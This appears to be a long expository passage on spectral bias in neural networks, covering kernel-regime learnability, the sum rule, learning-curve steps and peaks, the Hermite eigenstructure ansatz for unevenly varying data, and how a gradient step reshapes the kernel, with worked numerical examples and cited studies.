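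A higher learning rate can't close this gap. That kernel's largest eigenvalue, about 0.87, belongs to the constant function. If η exceeds 1/0.87, each step overshoots so far that the constant part of the error grows. Even at η = 1/0.87, the degree-4 polynomial needs about 20,000 steps.

A target that mixes degrees produces a training curve with a plateau. The function x₁³ has 70% of its variance at degree 1 and 30% at degree 3. The squared error along an eigenfunction falls as exp(−2λt), so the fraction of the variance still unlearned is

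0.7 exp(−0.266t) + 0.3 exp(−0.00056t)

By t = 20 this has dropped to 0.30. It doesn't reach 0.15 until t is about 1,240.

### From the training points to new inputs

The formula for c(t) averages the error over all possible inputs, whereas a real network trains on n of them. Several earlier proofs covered only the error at the training points, which can be small even when the error elsewhere is large. For example, the network without offsets passed through every training point of cos(3θ) but was badly wrong between them.

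Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, closed much of this gap. They compared the error of a finite-width network trained on finitely many examples with the ideal decay exp(−λt) over the whole input distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a width of order T⁴/ε² and a number of examples of order T²/ε² keep the mean squared difference between the two below t²ε at every time t up to T. For the part of the error along eigenfunctions with eigenvalues of at least λ, the difference also stays below ε/λ². The guarantee is therefore tightest for the functions that the network learns first.

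The theorem covers deep networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, and any bounded target. For a fixed stopping time, the width needs to grow only in proportion to the number of examples, while typical kernel-regime proofs require much faster growth. The theorem requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLUs, and assumes that the network's output starts at zero and that its initial kernel is close to the infinite-width one.

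The theorem still requires impractically large networks and datasets. Learning all eigenfunctions with eigenvalues of at least λ takes a time of about 1/λ, and the theorem then needs a width of order λ⁻⁸/ε² and λ⁻⁶/ε² examples. With λ = 0.01, that means on the order of 10¹⁶ units and 10¹² examples, even before dividing by ε². The theorem also covers training only up to the stopping time, and Bowman and Montúfar point to evidence that the kernel adapts to the target later in training.

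### Learnability and its sum rule

To find how many examples the network needs, suppose that training in the kernel regime continues until the network fits all n labels. The result is kernel regression, in which the learned function is a weighted sum of the kernel functions K(x, xᵢ) centred on the training inputs, with weights chosen to match every label. A ridge penalty δ on large weights would loosen the fit, but plain training doesn't include one.

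Let the labels come from an eigenfunction φ, scaled so that its mean square is 1. Its learnability is the average of φ(x) times the learned function, over new inputs x and over random training sets. It is 0 when there are no examples and 1 when the learner recovers φ completely. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived the formula

learnability of φ = λ/(λ + κ)

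The number κ is the same for every eigenfunction and acts as a threshold. The learner recovers most of an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue λ is well above κ, half of one with λ = κ, and almost nothing of one with λ well below κ.

A second result determines κ. The learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions add up to n − δ/κ, where n is the number of examples and δ is the ridge penalty. Without a penalty, the sum is n.

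The sum rule has a short proof when there are finitely many equally likely inputs. Kernel regression's predictions at all the inputs depend linearly on the target's values at those inputs, so a square matrix describes the relationship. The entry in row x and column z is how much the prediction at x rises when the target's value at z rises by one. The learnabilities add up to the sum of the diagonal entries. The diagonal entry is 1 at each training input, because the prediction there always equals the label, and 0 at every other input, because the target's value there isn't used in training. With n training inputs, the total is therefore n.

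This rule is exact for every training set, and it holds for any complete set of uncorrelated functions, including the eigenfunctions. The formula for a single eigenfunction is an approximation that treats the eigenfunctions' values as independent Gaussian numbers. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021), a plainer account of the same work, describes the eigenfunctions as being in a zero-sum competition. Raising one eigenvalue can only improve the learning of its own eigenfunction and can only worsen the learning of the others.

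### Forty examples in ten dimensions

Suppose a kernel in 10 dimensions has eigenvalues 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for degrees 0 to 3, and zero for all higher degrees. The multiplicities are 1, 10, 54 and 210. With 40 examples, the sum rule says

1/(1 + κ) + 10 × 0.1/(0.1 + κ) + 54 × 0.01/(0.01 + κ) + 210 × 0.001/(0.001 + κ) = 40

and the solution is κ ≈ 0.018. In the table, the share is the learnability times the multiplicity. The last column gives the average squared error on new inputs when the target is a single eigenfunction of that degree, as a fraction of the target's variance.

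| Degree | Eigenvalue | Multiplicity | Learnability | Share of the 40 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 54 | 0.36 | 19.4 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 210 | 0.05 | 11.1 | 1.48 |

Now let the target be the degree-2 harmonic that varies along one direction w. The learner recovers only 36% of it, even though nine angles are enough to specify w, because the 19.4 units that go to degree 2 are spread evenly over all 54 functions of that degree. The kernel is the same for every direction, and the labels don't change it.

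A kernel that singled out w would do far better. The 54 degree-2 eigenvalues add up to 0.54, and if the target function had all of that and the other 53 had none, κ would fall to about 0.006 and the learnability would rise to 0.99 with the same 40 examples. But this kernel would fail on the same function rotated to another direction, so it is only useful to someone who already knows w. A fully connected network in the kernel regime needs enough examples for the whole degenerate family to learn one member of it. In this example, reaching a learnability of 0.5 takes about 13 examples at degree 1, 56 at degree 2 and 165 at degree 3.

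The test errors come from a companion formula. If L is the learnability of the target, the error is (1 − L)² multiplied by

n/(n − sum of the squares of all the learnabilities)

which is 1.65 here. This second factor accounts for the learner mistaking one function for another. At degree 3 it pushes the error to 1.48, so a learner that always answered zero would do better than one trained on 40 examples.

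Even the first training example can increase the error. With one labelled input, the learned function is a multiple of the kernel centred there, and here most of that function is a constant. If the true target is linear, fitting this mostly constant function raises the average error from 1 to 1.07. Simon and colleagues found that the error rises at first for every eigenfunction with an eigenvalue below half the ratio of Σλ² to Σλ, which is 0.2 here. They derived this condition to explain earlier experiments in which more data had made kernel regression worse from the start.

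### Why degree k needs about dᵏ examples

All N(d, k) harmonics of degree k have the same learnability, and the learnabilities of all harmonics add up to at most n, so each harmonic of degree k has learnability at most n/N(d, k). For large d, N(d, k) is close to dᵏ/k!. With 1,000 inputs there are 500,499 harmonics of degree 2. From 10,000 examples, the learner recovers at most 2% of any one of them, so its error is at least 96% of the variance. The earlier argument from symmetry alone gave a bound of similar size for quadratic functions without assuming a fixed kernel.

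This gives the number of examples necessary. It is also roughly sufficient. The total for each degree, eigenvalue times multiplicity, stays about constant as d grows, as Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) confirmed for a ten-layer network in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*. Call this total hₖ, so that the eigenvalue is hₖ/N(d, k). Suppose n is much larger than N(d, k) and much smaller than N(d, k + 1). The degrees up to k can use up only a small part of the n units. The rest goes to the higher degrees, whose eigenvalues are far below κ, so each of their learnabilities is about λ/κ. Adding these up gives

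n ≈ (hₖ₊₁ + hₖ₊₂ + …)/κ

and κ is therefore of order 1/n. An eigenvalue of degree k is of order 1/N(d, k), which is much larger, so the learner recovers nearly all of that degree. An eigenvalue of degree k + 1 is much smaller than κ, and the learner recovers almost nothing.

The separation is sharp only in very high dimension. For example, suppose d = 100, there are 30,000 examples, and degrees 0 to 4 all have the same total eigenvalue. Degrees 1 to 4 then have multiplicities of 100, 5,049, 171,600 and about 4.4 million, and their learnabilities are 0.99, 0.73, 0.07 and 0.003.

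Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved the limiting statement in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. If the number of examples lies strictly between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, with a small margin in the exponent, then a method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can fit at most a polynomial of degree k. Kernel regression with a vanishing ridge penalty achieves this. The paper also shows that fitting higher degrees requires more hidden units. With unlimited data and between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹ hidden units, training only the output weights fits degree k, and the linearized version of training the hidden weights fits degree k + 1.

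When x has 1,000 Gaussian coordinates, a fixed rotation-invariant kernel needs thousands of examples to learn the degree-1 part of sin(w·x), which accounts for 85% of the variance. Most of the variance of sin(5w·x) lies at degree 15 and above, and there are more than 10³² harmonics of degree 15. No dataset will ever be large enough for such a kernel to learn that function, although it varies along only one direction. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) also uses functions of this kind, called ridge functions, as the case where lazy training, another name for the kernel regime, fails.

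A function can need many examples even when few eigenfunctions share its degree. On the corners of a cube with d inputs, the parity of all the bits is the only eigenfunction of degree d. Yang and Salman proved that the eigenvalues of the odd degrees fall as the degree rises, so when d is odd, every other odd-degree eigenfunction has at least as large a learnability as parity. There are 2ᵈ⁻¹ eigenfunctions of odd degree, and Simon and colleagues concluded that the error on parity after n examples is at least (1 − n/2ᵈ⁻¹)². With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, that is 82% of the variance.

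### Steps and peaks in the test error

If a target has parts of several degrees, its test error falls in steps as the training set grows. According to Bordelon and colleagues, when the number of examples is αdᵏ and d is large, the learner has already recovered the parts of degree below k and has learned nothing of those above k. The error for degree k falls as 1/α² once α is large. They saw the steps in kernel regression on 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs, where the error dropped sharply at about 20 examples and again at about 210, the numbers of eigenfunctions of degree 1 and degree 2 for that kernel. A larger ridge penalty smoothed out the steps.

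The error can also rise between the steps. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) explain why in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*. While the learner is working on degree k, the higher-degree parts of the target act like random noise in the labels, because the learner can't yet represent them properly. The kernel's eigenvalues for those higher degrees act like a ridge penalty, because they supply many weakly weighted functions that can absorb noise with little effect on predictions for new inputs.

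If those higher eigenvalues are small, the test error peaks when the number of examples matches the number of functions that the learner can use. In the ten-dimensional example, removing the 210 functions of degree 3 leaves 65. With 64 examples, fitting every label then uses almost all of the learner's freedom, and any noise in the labels enters the test error multiplied by about 65. With the degree-3 functions included, the factor is only 1.8, because together they take up more than a third of the 64 units, with each function taking a small portion. This is a form of double descent, in which the test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again.

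*Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Xiao, Hu et al., 2022) derives the whole learning curve for inputs on a sphere, including the hard cases where the number of examples n is proportional to a power of d. The curve can have peaks whenever n is near dᵏ/k!. The height of a peak depends on the ratio of the total eigenvalue of degree k to the total of all higher degrees, and it grows as the square root of that ratio when the ratio is large. The proof assumes that the high-degree part of the target has random coefficients, but experiments suggest the formula also works for a single fixed target.

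The formula was accurate at sizes where a theory for infinite dimension might well have failed. It matched the simulated errors up to 24,000 examples for a fully connected kernel in 24 dimensions, whose total eigenvalue fell by a factor of 32 from each degree to the next. Xiao and colleagues varied that factor in simulations with a simple convolutional kernel. The curves had several peaks at factors of 32 and 128 but fell steadily at 8 and 2.

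Ordinary ReLU networks are nearer the smooth end. For the two-layer ReLU kernel with offsets in 10 dimensions, the total eigenvalue is 0.46 for degree 2 and 0.33 for all higher degrees, a ratio of only 1.4. Canatar and colleagues found that extra layers flatten the ReLU kernel's spectrum at low degrees, which strengthens the built-in ridge effect. They also showed that an explicit ridge penalty of the right size gives the lowest error at every point of a learning stage and removes the peak in error.

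### Stopping early

Training time and the number of examples affect learning through the same threshold, κ. For linear models, stopping gradient flow at time t gives nearly the same test error as training to the end with a ridge penalty of δ = n/t. Simon and colleagues put this penalty into the sum rule. Its term there, δ/κ, can't exceed n, so κ can't fall below 1/t however many examples there are. A model trained for time t therefore learns only the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above about 1/t, and more data can't add others.

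In the ten-dimensional example, doubling the data barely helps when training time is the limit. If training stops at t = 10, going from 40 to 80 examples raises the learnability of a degree-2 function only from 0.07 to 0.08. If training runs to the end, learnability rises from 0.36 to 0.66.

This explains a pattern that Nakkiran and colleagues found in image classifiers and named the deep bootstrap. Networks trained on datasets of different sizes have nearly the same test error at a given step, until the network with less data has fitted its training set. Simon and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a convolutional network on photographs and with kernel regression on handwritten digits. For kernel regression, the curves separated at about the time the formula predicts, when 1/t reaches the value of κ that the dataset alone would give. The calculation did not include the convolutional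 network's kernel, so the match there is only a resemblance between curves.

### How well the theory predicts trained networks

Simon and colleagues tested the sum rule on a circle of 10 points, using each of the 10 eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The learnabilities summed to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide trained networks, with ReLU or tanh activations and with one or four hidden layers. For networks with four hidden layers of 500 ReLU units, the predicted learnabilities and test errors agreed well with the measured ones for every target. These targets were eigenfunctions on a circle, a cube and a sphere, and pairs of classes from two image collections.

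Bordelon and colleagues had already obtained similar results with a two-layer network of 10,000 units on 30 inputs. A network with more layers and 500 units in each began to improve on a degree-2 target only after about 200 examples, and it did not improve on a degree-4 target over the range they tried. The theory fitted both networks. It also fitted a network trained on up to 8,000 images of digits, once they had computed the kernel's eigenvalues from the images.

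For real images, how easy a task is depends on the labels as well as the eigenvalues. Canatar and colleagues compared telling 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s. The kernel had very similar eigenvalues on both pairs, but the error fell faster for 0s and 1s. The labels for that pair had more of their variance along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. The theory predicted both learning curves accurately.

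The agreement between theory and experiment has limits. Simon and colleagues tested networks on an eight-dimensional cube, reducing the width from infinity to 20 units. The predictions remained informative down to a width of about 50, and narrower networks still learned low degrees better than high ones. Higher learning rates sped up training, but the results tended to match the theory less well. Canatar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear target with 25 inputs. Its error followed the theory up to a certain number of examples and then departed from it, which they attribute to the network's finite width.

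All three papers scale the weights so that the kernel stays nearly constant in wide networks. Many of their targets were single eigenfunctions of the kernel or sums of functions of the same degree with many random directions. A network that moved its hidden weights towards one useful direction would gain little on these sums. The tests strongly support the theory inside the kernel regime, but they are weak evidence about what an ordinary network does with a single-direction target.

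## Data that vary more in some directions than in others

Rotational symmetry makes all input directions equally easy to learn only if the data are distributed the same way in every direction, and real data aren't. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so their sum varies a lot from one photograph to the next, while their difference varies little. A function of the sum and the same function of the difference are therefore not equally easy to learn, and the eigenvalues of the network's kernel measure the gap in difficulty.

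### Covariance and principal directions

For inputs x with mean zero, the entry in row i and column j of the covariance matrix S is the average of xᵢxⱼ, so the diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates. The variance of any projection w·x is wᵀSw.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their average product is 0.9. The projection on (1, 1)/√2 then has variance 1.9, and the projection on (1, −1)/√2 has variance 0.1. These are the largest and smallest variances along any unit vector, and the two vectors are called the principal directions of the data. Data in d dimensions have d principal directions, all perpendicular to one another, and the projections of the data on any two are uncorrelated. Let u₁, u₂, … be the principal directions and γ₁, γ₂, … their variances, in decreasing order. For isotropic data all the variances are equal, and every direction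 counts as principal.

The effective dimension measures how many directions the data vary in appreciably. It is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, which equals d for isotropic data and 1.1 for the two pixels. CIFAR-5m contains more than five million small synthetic photographs, each a list of 3,072 numbers. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* that its effective dimension is only about 9.

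### The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz

Karkada and colleagues proposed a formula for the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues of any rotation-invariant kernel on data that vary more in some directions than in others. The formula uses only the kernel and the data's covariance matrix. They call it the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution.

The polynomials u, u² − 1 and u³ − 3u, which earlier split a function of a Gaussian number into degrees, are Hermite polynomials. Scaled to have a mean square of 1, the first three are

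h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6

They require a number z with variance one, so the ansatz first rescales each principal coordinate to zᵢ = uᵢ·x/√γᵢ. Products such as h₂(z₁)h₁(z₂), which has degree 3, then form a complete set of uncorrelated functions on Gaussian data. According to the ansatz, these products are approximately the kernel's eigenfunctions. If a product has degree aᵢ in zᵢ and total degree k, its eigenvalue is approximately

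λ = cₖ · γ₁^a₁ · γ₂^a₂ · …

The coefficients cₖ describe the network. For inputs of equal length, they are the coefficients of the kernel's power series in x·x':

K(x, x') = c₀ + c₁(x·x') + (c₂/2)(x·x')² + (c₃/6)(x·x')³ + …

The product of variances comes from averaging this series over the data. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ that already lie along the principal directions, the squared term contains c₂x₁x₂x₁'x₂'. Multiplying this by z₁'z₂' and averaging over the training point x' gives c₂√γ₁√γ₂x₁x₂, which equals c₂γ₁γ₂z₁z₂. This is the original function z₁z₂ multiplied by c₂γ₁γ₂, as the formula predicts.

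The quadratic function h₂(z₁) is not an exact eigenfunction, because averaging the same term against h₂(z₁') gives c₂γ₁²(h₂(z₁) + 1/√2), which contains an extra constant. The constant has little effect if c₂γ₁² is much smaller than c₀, the approximate eigenvalue of the constant function. The ansatz as a whole requires cₖ₊₁γ₁ to be much smaller than cₖ.

If every direction has the same variance γ, the formula reduces to λ = cₖγᵏ, so all functions of degree k again have the same eigenvalue. For 10 Gaussian inputs there are 10 functions of degree 1, 55 of degree 2 and 220 of degree 3. The counts for degrees 2 and 3 are slightly higher than on a sphere because the length of x now varies too.

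Karkada and colleagues proved the ansatz for Gaussian data in the limit of a very wide Gaussian kernel, and for power series whose coefficients fall very fast. In concurrent work, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, showed how the eigenvalues of polynomial kernels inherit the decay of the data's variances. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, proved that the eigenvalue formula for such kernels becomes exact as the effective dimension grows. They conjecture, with numerical support, that Hermite polynomials can be used in place of the true eigenfunctions.

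### A square before a straight line

Suppose the data have variances 4 and 0.1 along two principal directions, and the kernel has coefficients c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.05. The last column of the table gives the training time, in the units used earlier, needed to reduce the error along each eigenfunction to 1% in the kernel regime.

| Function | Degree | Eigenvalue | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1.2 |
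| h₂(z₁) | 2 | 0.05 × 4² = 0.8 | 5.8 |
| z₂ | 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 46 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 0.05 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 230 |
| h₂(z₂) | 2 | 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005 | 9,200 |

The network learns the square along the strong direction eight times as fast as the linear function along the weak one, so degree alone no longer determines the order of learning. Within a single direction, the network still learns lower-degree functions first. If the same total variance were split evenly, with 2.05 in each direction, both linear functions would have eigenvalue 2.05 and all three quadratic ones 0.21.

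Applying h₂ to the weak direction instead of the strong one makes its eigenvalue 1,600 times smaller, which is the square of the 40-to-1 ratio between the variances. At degree 3, the eigenvalue would be 64,000 times smaller, the cube of that ratio.

The network no longer learns sin(w·x) and sin(v·x) equally fast either. If w points along the strong direction and v along the weak one, the two functions are sin(x₁) and sin(x₂). Since x₂ rarely leaves the range from −0.6 to 0.6, sin(x₂) is almost a straight line, with 99.8% of its variance at degree 1. The range of x₁ is about −4 to 4, more than a full wave, so sin(x₁) has only 15% of its variance at degree 1, with 39% at degree 3 and 31% at degree 5. Suppose that each coefficient is a twentieth of the one before. The eigenvalues along the strong direction are then 4, 0.16 and 0.0064 for degrees 1, 3 and 5, compared with 0.1 for the linear function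 along the weak direction. The network therefore learns the degree-1 and degree-3 parts of sin(x₁), which hold 54% of its variance, sooner than it learns sin(x₂), but the degree-5 part takes about 16 times as long as sin(x₂).

### Tests on images and on trained networks

Karkada and colleagues compared the formula with numerically computed eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. They used a Gaussian kernel on Gaussian data and on CIFAR-5m, a Laplace kernel (which falls off exponentially with distance) on photographs of house numbers from SVHN, and the NTK of a ReLU network on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The eigenvalues agreed closely in all four cases. Eigenfunctions with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix freely, so they compared groups of eigenfunctions instead of single ones, and the groups also matched well.

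They then used the predicted eigenvalues in the theory of learnability to predict how test error falls as the number of examples grows. This also requires knowing how the target's variance divides among the Hermite polynomials, which they estimated from 80,000 labelled images. These polynomials overlap slightly on real images, so a simple estimate counts some of the variance twice. To avoid this, they went through the polynomials from low degree to high and removed from each one whatever it shared with those before it.

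The predictions were accurate for single polynomials and for real labels, including vehicles versus animals and even versus odd house numbers. Modelling the same images as isotropic gave very different curves, so the predictions have to account for the data's uneven variation. The method still needs labels, since measuring a target fully is as hard as learning it, but one measurement works for every kernel.

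Karkada and colleagues tested whether the order also holds outside the kernel regime. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, scaled so that the hidden weights moved enough to change the kernel. The target was a single Hermite polynomial, on CIFAR-5m or on Gaussian data with 200 inputs of unequal variance. Each step used 1,024 fresh examples, and training stopped when the squared error reached 0.1. The first-layer weights grew along the inputs that the target used.

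The training time scaled as the inverse square root of the predicted eigenvalue, whereas in the kernel regime it scales as the inverse. A function with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller therefore took ten times as long to learn, instead of a hundred times. In the two-variance example, the network would still learn the square along the strong direction before the linear function along the weak one, but the linear function would take 2.8 times as long as the square instead of 8 times.

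This relationship is empirical but fairly robust. Changing the width, depth, learning rate, batch size or data variances left the exponent at about one half. It rose to 1 when the researchers rescaled the network so that its hidden weights barely changed during training. It fell to about 0.4 when they rescaled the network the opposite way, though they suspect this value depends on the other settings.

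### Where the ansatz fails

The ansatz can fail for three reasons, and Karkada and colleagues produced a failure of each kind. One reason is that the coefficients cₖ fall too slowly. On Gaussian data whose strongest direction had variance 0.83, they gradually narrowed the Gaussian kernel. Once its width reached about 1, the formula ranked high degrees above low ones, and the eigenfunctions it predicted no longer matched the true ones.

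The ReLU kernel has a related problem. Its coefficients eventually grow without limit, so the formula predicts eigenvalues that start rising again at some high degree. The kernel's actual eigenvalues can't do this because their sum is finite. The researchers got good agreement by cutting the series off, usually between degrees 5 and 10.

The formula can also fail when the data have a low effective dimension. It treats the kernel as a function of x·x' alone, which for most kernels is right only if all inputs have about the same length. Gaussian inputs have about the same length when their variance is spread across many directions. An effective dimension of about 20 was enough for the formula to work with the Laplace kernel, and it worked with the smoother Gaussian kernel even when the effective dimension was low.

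For the ReLU kernel on ImageNet, the researchers partly evened out the variances, which brought the effective dimension to about 40, and scaled every image to length one. The test closest to a fully connected ReLU network therefore used images with much more even variances than raw pixels have, so the agreement is weaker evidence about training on raw pixels than it seems.

The remaining cause is data that are too far from Gaussian, because the formula uses only the covariance. Agreement was good on the CIFAR-10 photographs, worse on house numbers, worse still on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and worst on a table describing mushrooms, where the formula predicted only the rough trend. The formula therefore works better on complicated images than on simple ones.

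### How many examples a strong direction saves

Rizzi and colleagues derived learning curves for Gaussian data whose j-th variance is proportional to j^−α. With α = 0 the data are isotropic, and a larger α concentrates the variance in fewer directions. For a target along one principal direction, they scaled the projection to have variance one, so that targets along different directions differ only in how much the data vary along them.

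If α is below 1, a fixed kernel needs about d^(m(1−α)) examples to learn a degree-m component along the strongest direction. Along the weakest direction it needs about dᵐ, the same as on isotropic data. With d = 1,000 and α = 0.5, the strongest direction holds 1/62 of the total variance. If the total variance is one, the squared coordinate along that direction has an eigenvalue of about c₂/3,800. The threshold for learning is of order 1/n, so a few thousand examples should be enough to learn it, compared with roughly a million along the weakest direction.

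Most directions do not reduce the number of examples needed in this way. For a target along a randomly chosen direction, the average number needed grows with the same power of d as on isotropic data, as long as α is below 1. When α is above 1, a few directions hold nearly all the variance. The error for a target along the strongest direction then falls as a power of the number of examples, while a target along the weakest one remains as hard to learn as before or becomes slightly harder. These results for single directions rely on the Hermite conjecture.

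On isotropic data, accuracy on a target of degree m improves at about dᵐ examples, and the error due to noisy labels peaks there too. When the variances are uneven, a target along a high-variance direction becomes learnable with far fewer examples. The peak is lower but stays near dᵐ, where most functions of degree m become learnable.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues had already analysed a simpler case in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020). Of d input directions, d₀ strong ones have a large variance r², the rest have variance 1, and the target depends only on the strong ones. A fixed kernel needs about Dᵏ examples to learn a target of degree k, where D is the larger of d₀ and d/r². With 1,000 directions, 10 of them strong with variance 25, D is 40, so a quadratic target takes on the order of 1,600 examples instead of a million. The ansatz gives a similar answer, because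 each strong direction holds about 1/50 of the total variance.

This may explain why fixed kernels do well on some image tasks despite the huge numbers of examples they need on isotropic data. The strong directions of image data are smooth patterns of brightness, and the weak ones are fine detail. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that image labels depend mainly on the smooth patterns. (Smoothness here concerns how brightness changes across one picture, and not how fast the target changes from one picture to another.)

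One experiment tested the idea on 60,000 pictures of clothing by adding noise to the fine detail of both training and test images, which makes the data vary more equally in all directions. Without noise, a two-layer network, its fixed-kernel counterparts and a quadratic fit had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the accuracy of the kernel methods fell rapidly, while the trained network's accuracy also fell but stayed well above theirs. The kernel methods evidently relied on the directions in which the data varied most to pick out the relevant ones, and the network, whose hidden weights could change during training, relied on them less.

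### Crowded and sparse regions

Data can also be denser in some regions than in others. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) studied this with inputs spread unevenly around a circle. They used the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network with offsets in which only the hidden layer is trained.

If p(x) is the density of the data at angle x, every eigenfunction f of this kernel satisfies

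f''(x) = −(p(x)/πλ) f(x)

They derived this equation by differentiating the definition of an eigenfunction six times, for densities that are constant on each arc. On an arc with density p, the solutions are waves of frequency k with k² = p/(πλ). A single eigenfunction therefore oscillates faster where the data are denser, at a frequency proportional to √p. Solving for λ gives p/(πk²), so the time to learn a wave of frequency k is proportional to k²/p. For example, a wave of frequency 4 takes as long to learn as a wave of frequency 2 in a region with a quarter of the density.

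Basri and colleagues trained networks on sine waves over three arcs with data densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Networks learned faster on the two denser arcs than on the sparsest, by median factors of 1.96 and 3.89, close to the predicted 2 and 4. On an ordinary sphere, where the data in one hemisphere were two, three or four times as dense as in the other, the factors were 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. They attribute the shortfall to sampling. Their rule for higher dimensions remains a conjecture. For nonuniform data more generally, *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that networks still learn low frequencies first.

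Stopping training early can keep a network from fitting noise. But if a smooth signal carries fast-varying noise, the network may fit the noise where data are dense before it has finished fitting the signal where data are sparse. In that case, no single stopping time is right for both regions.

### Principal modes and low frequencies

In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) argue that networks are biased towards the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns across examples that account for most of the variation in the inputs. On this view, networks prefer low frequencies only when the strongest modes are low-frequency waves.

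Combette and colleagues study fully connected networks with smooth activations, such as sine or tanh, in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth. They prove that the NTK becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for two inputs, provided the initial weights have the one variance at which the similarity between two inputs is preserved through arbitrarily many layers. If the inputs are not too large, this output correlation is close to the correlation between the inputs. For inputs of length one, the kernel is then roughly proportional to x·x', whose eigenfunctions are linear functions along the principal directions of the data, with the data's variances along those directions as eigenvalues.

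Their example starts from a position s on a line. The network receives many features of the form sin(ws + b) instead of s itself, with the frequencies w drawn from a Gaussian centred on μ. The kernel's eigenvalues are then largest for waves of frequency μ in s. If μ is 20 and the standard deviation of w is 8, a wave of frequency 20 has an eigenvalue about 11 times that of a very slow wave, so the network learns the fast wave first.

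This is consistent with spectral bias in the inputs that the network receives. A wave in s with a frequency near μ is close to a linear (degree-1) function of the sine features. Rahaman and colleagues saw the same effect when they bent an interval into a flower-shaped curve, which made high-frequency waves along it easier to learn.

The principal-mode account is also incomplete for networks of ordinary depth. A kernel exactly proportional to x·x' can produce only linear functions, so a network must learn everything else through the higher coefficients, which the limit makes small. In the example with variances 4 and 0.1, ranking the principal modes correctly puts z₁ before z₂ but omits h₂(z₁), which the kernel learns after z₁ and before z₂.

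## Single-direction functions when the hidden layer learns

In the kernel regime, the labels don't affect the kernel, so only uneven data can make one direction easier to learn than another. When the hidden weights move far enough to change the kernel, the labels can also make some directions easier to learn. Training is still rotation-equivariant, so rotating the data also rotates the directions that training favors.

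### What one large gradient step does

Take standard Gaussian inputs, labels y = g(w·x), and a two-layer network whose output starts near zero. The error on each example is then about −y, so the first gradient step adds to every hidden unit's weight vector roughly a multiple of the same vector:

average over the examples of y x

The components of x perpendicular to w are independent of the label and average out, which leaves a vector along w. Its length is the average of t g(t) for a standard Gaussian number t, which is 0.61 for sin(w·x). With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, sampling noise adds a perpendicular part of length about 0.21, so after a large step the units' weights clearly shift towards w. For sin(5w·x) the part along w has length only 0.00002, too small to detect beside the random part, which has length 0.22.

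Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, derived how such a step changes the kernel of a two-layer network when only the output weights train afterwards. After the step, the weight vectors behave like draws from a Gaussian with extra variance along w. The new kernel equals the old one applied to inputs stretched along w, so the step has nearly the same effect as giving the data more variance in that direction. If the weights' variance along w becomes nine times their variance in other directions, the linear function w·x has nine times the eigenvalue of v·x for any v perpendicular to w. The kernel's leading eigenfunction, previously the length of x, also gains a term quadratic in w·x.

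Lobo and colleagues compared a trained network of 400 units with the stretched kernel in a test with 300 inputs and the profile 2t² + 3t + 4 sin(2t). The kernel had w built in, which the network had to learn. As the training set grew, the network's test error approached the kernel's. The proof assumes that the average of t g(t) is not zero.

### Kernel norm and weight norm

Comparing a function's norm when the hidden weights can move with its norm when they are fixed shows what a network gains by moving them. In the kernel regime, the relevant norm is the kernel norm. Its square is the sum, over all the kernel's eigenfunctions, of the function's squared coefficient divided by the eigenvalue. Among all functions that fit the training data, kernel regression without a ridge penalty returns the one with the smallest kernel norm.

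High-degree functions have large norms because their eigenvalues are small. For the cubic function (w·x)³ on a sphere in 10 dimensions, scaled to variance one, the squared norm is about 0.7/0.133 + 0.3/0.00028, or 5 + 1,070, using the variance shares and ReLU eigenvalues given earlier. In 1,000 dimensions, the same cubic has 40% of its variance at degree 3. There are about 167 million harmonics of that degree, and the eigenvalues still add up to 3, so the squared norm is at least 22 million.

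Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, sets this cost beside a second one. Write the function as an average over ReLU units pointing in all directions v:

f(x) = average over unit vectors v of p(v) max(0, v·x)

where p(v) is the output weight on the units that point along v. The squared kernel norm is the smallest possible average of p(v)². The weight norm, which Bach calls the variation norm, is the smallest possible average of |p(v)|. The kernel norm is never smaller than the weight norm.

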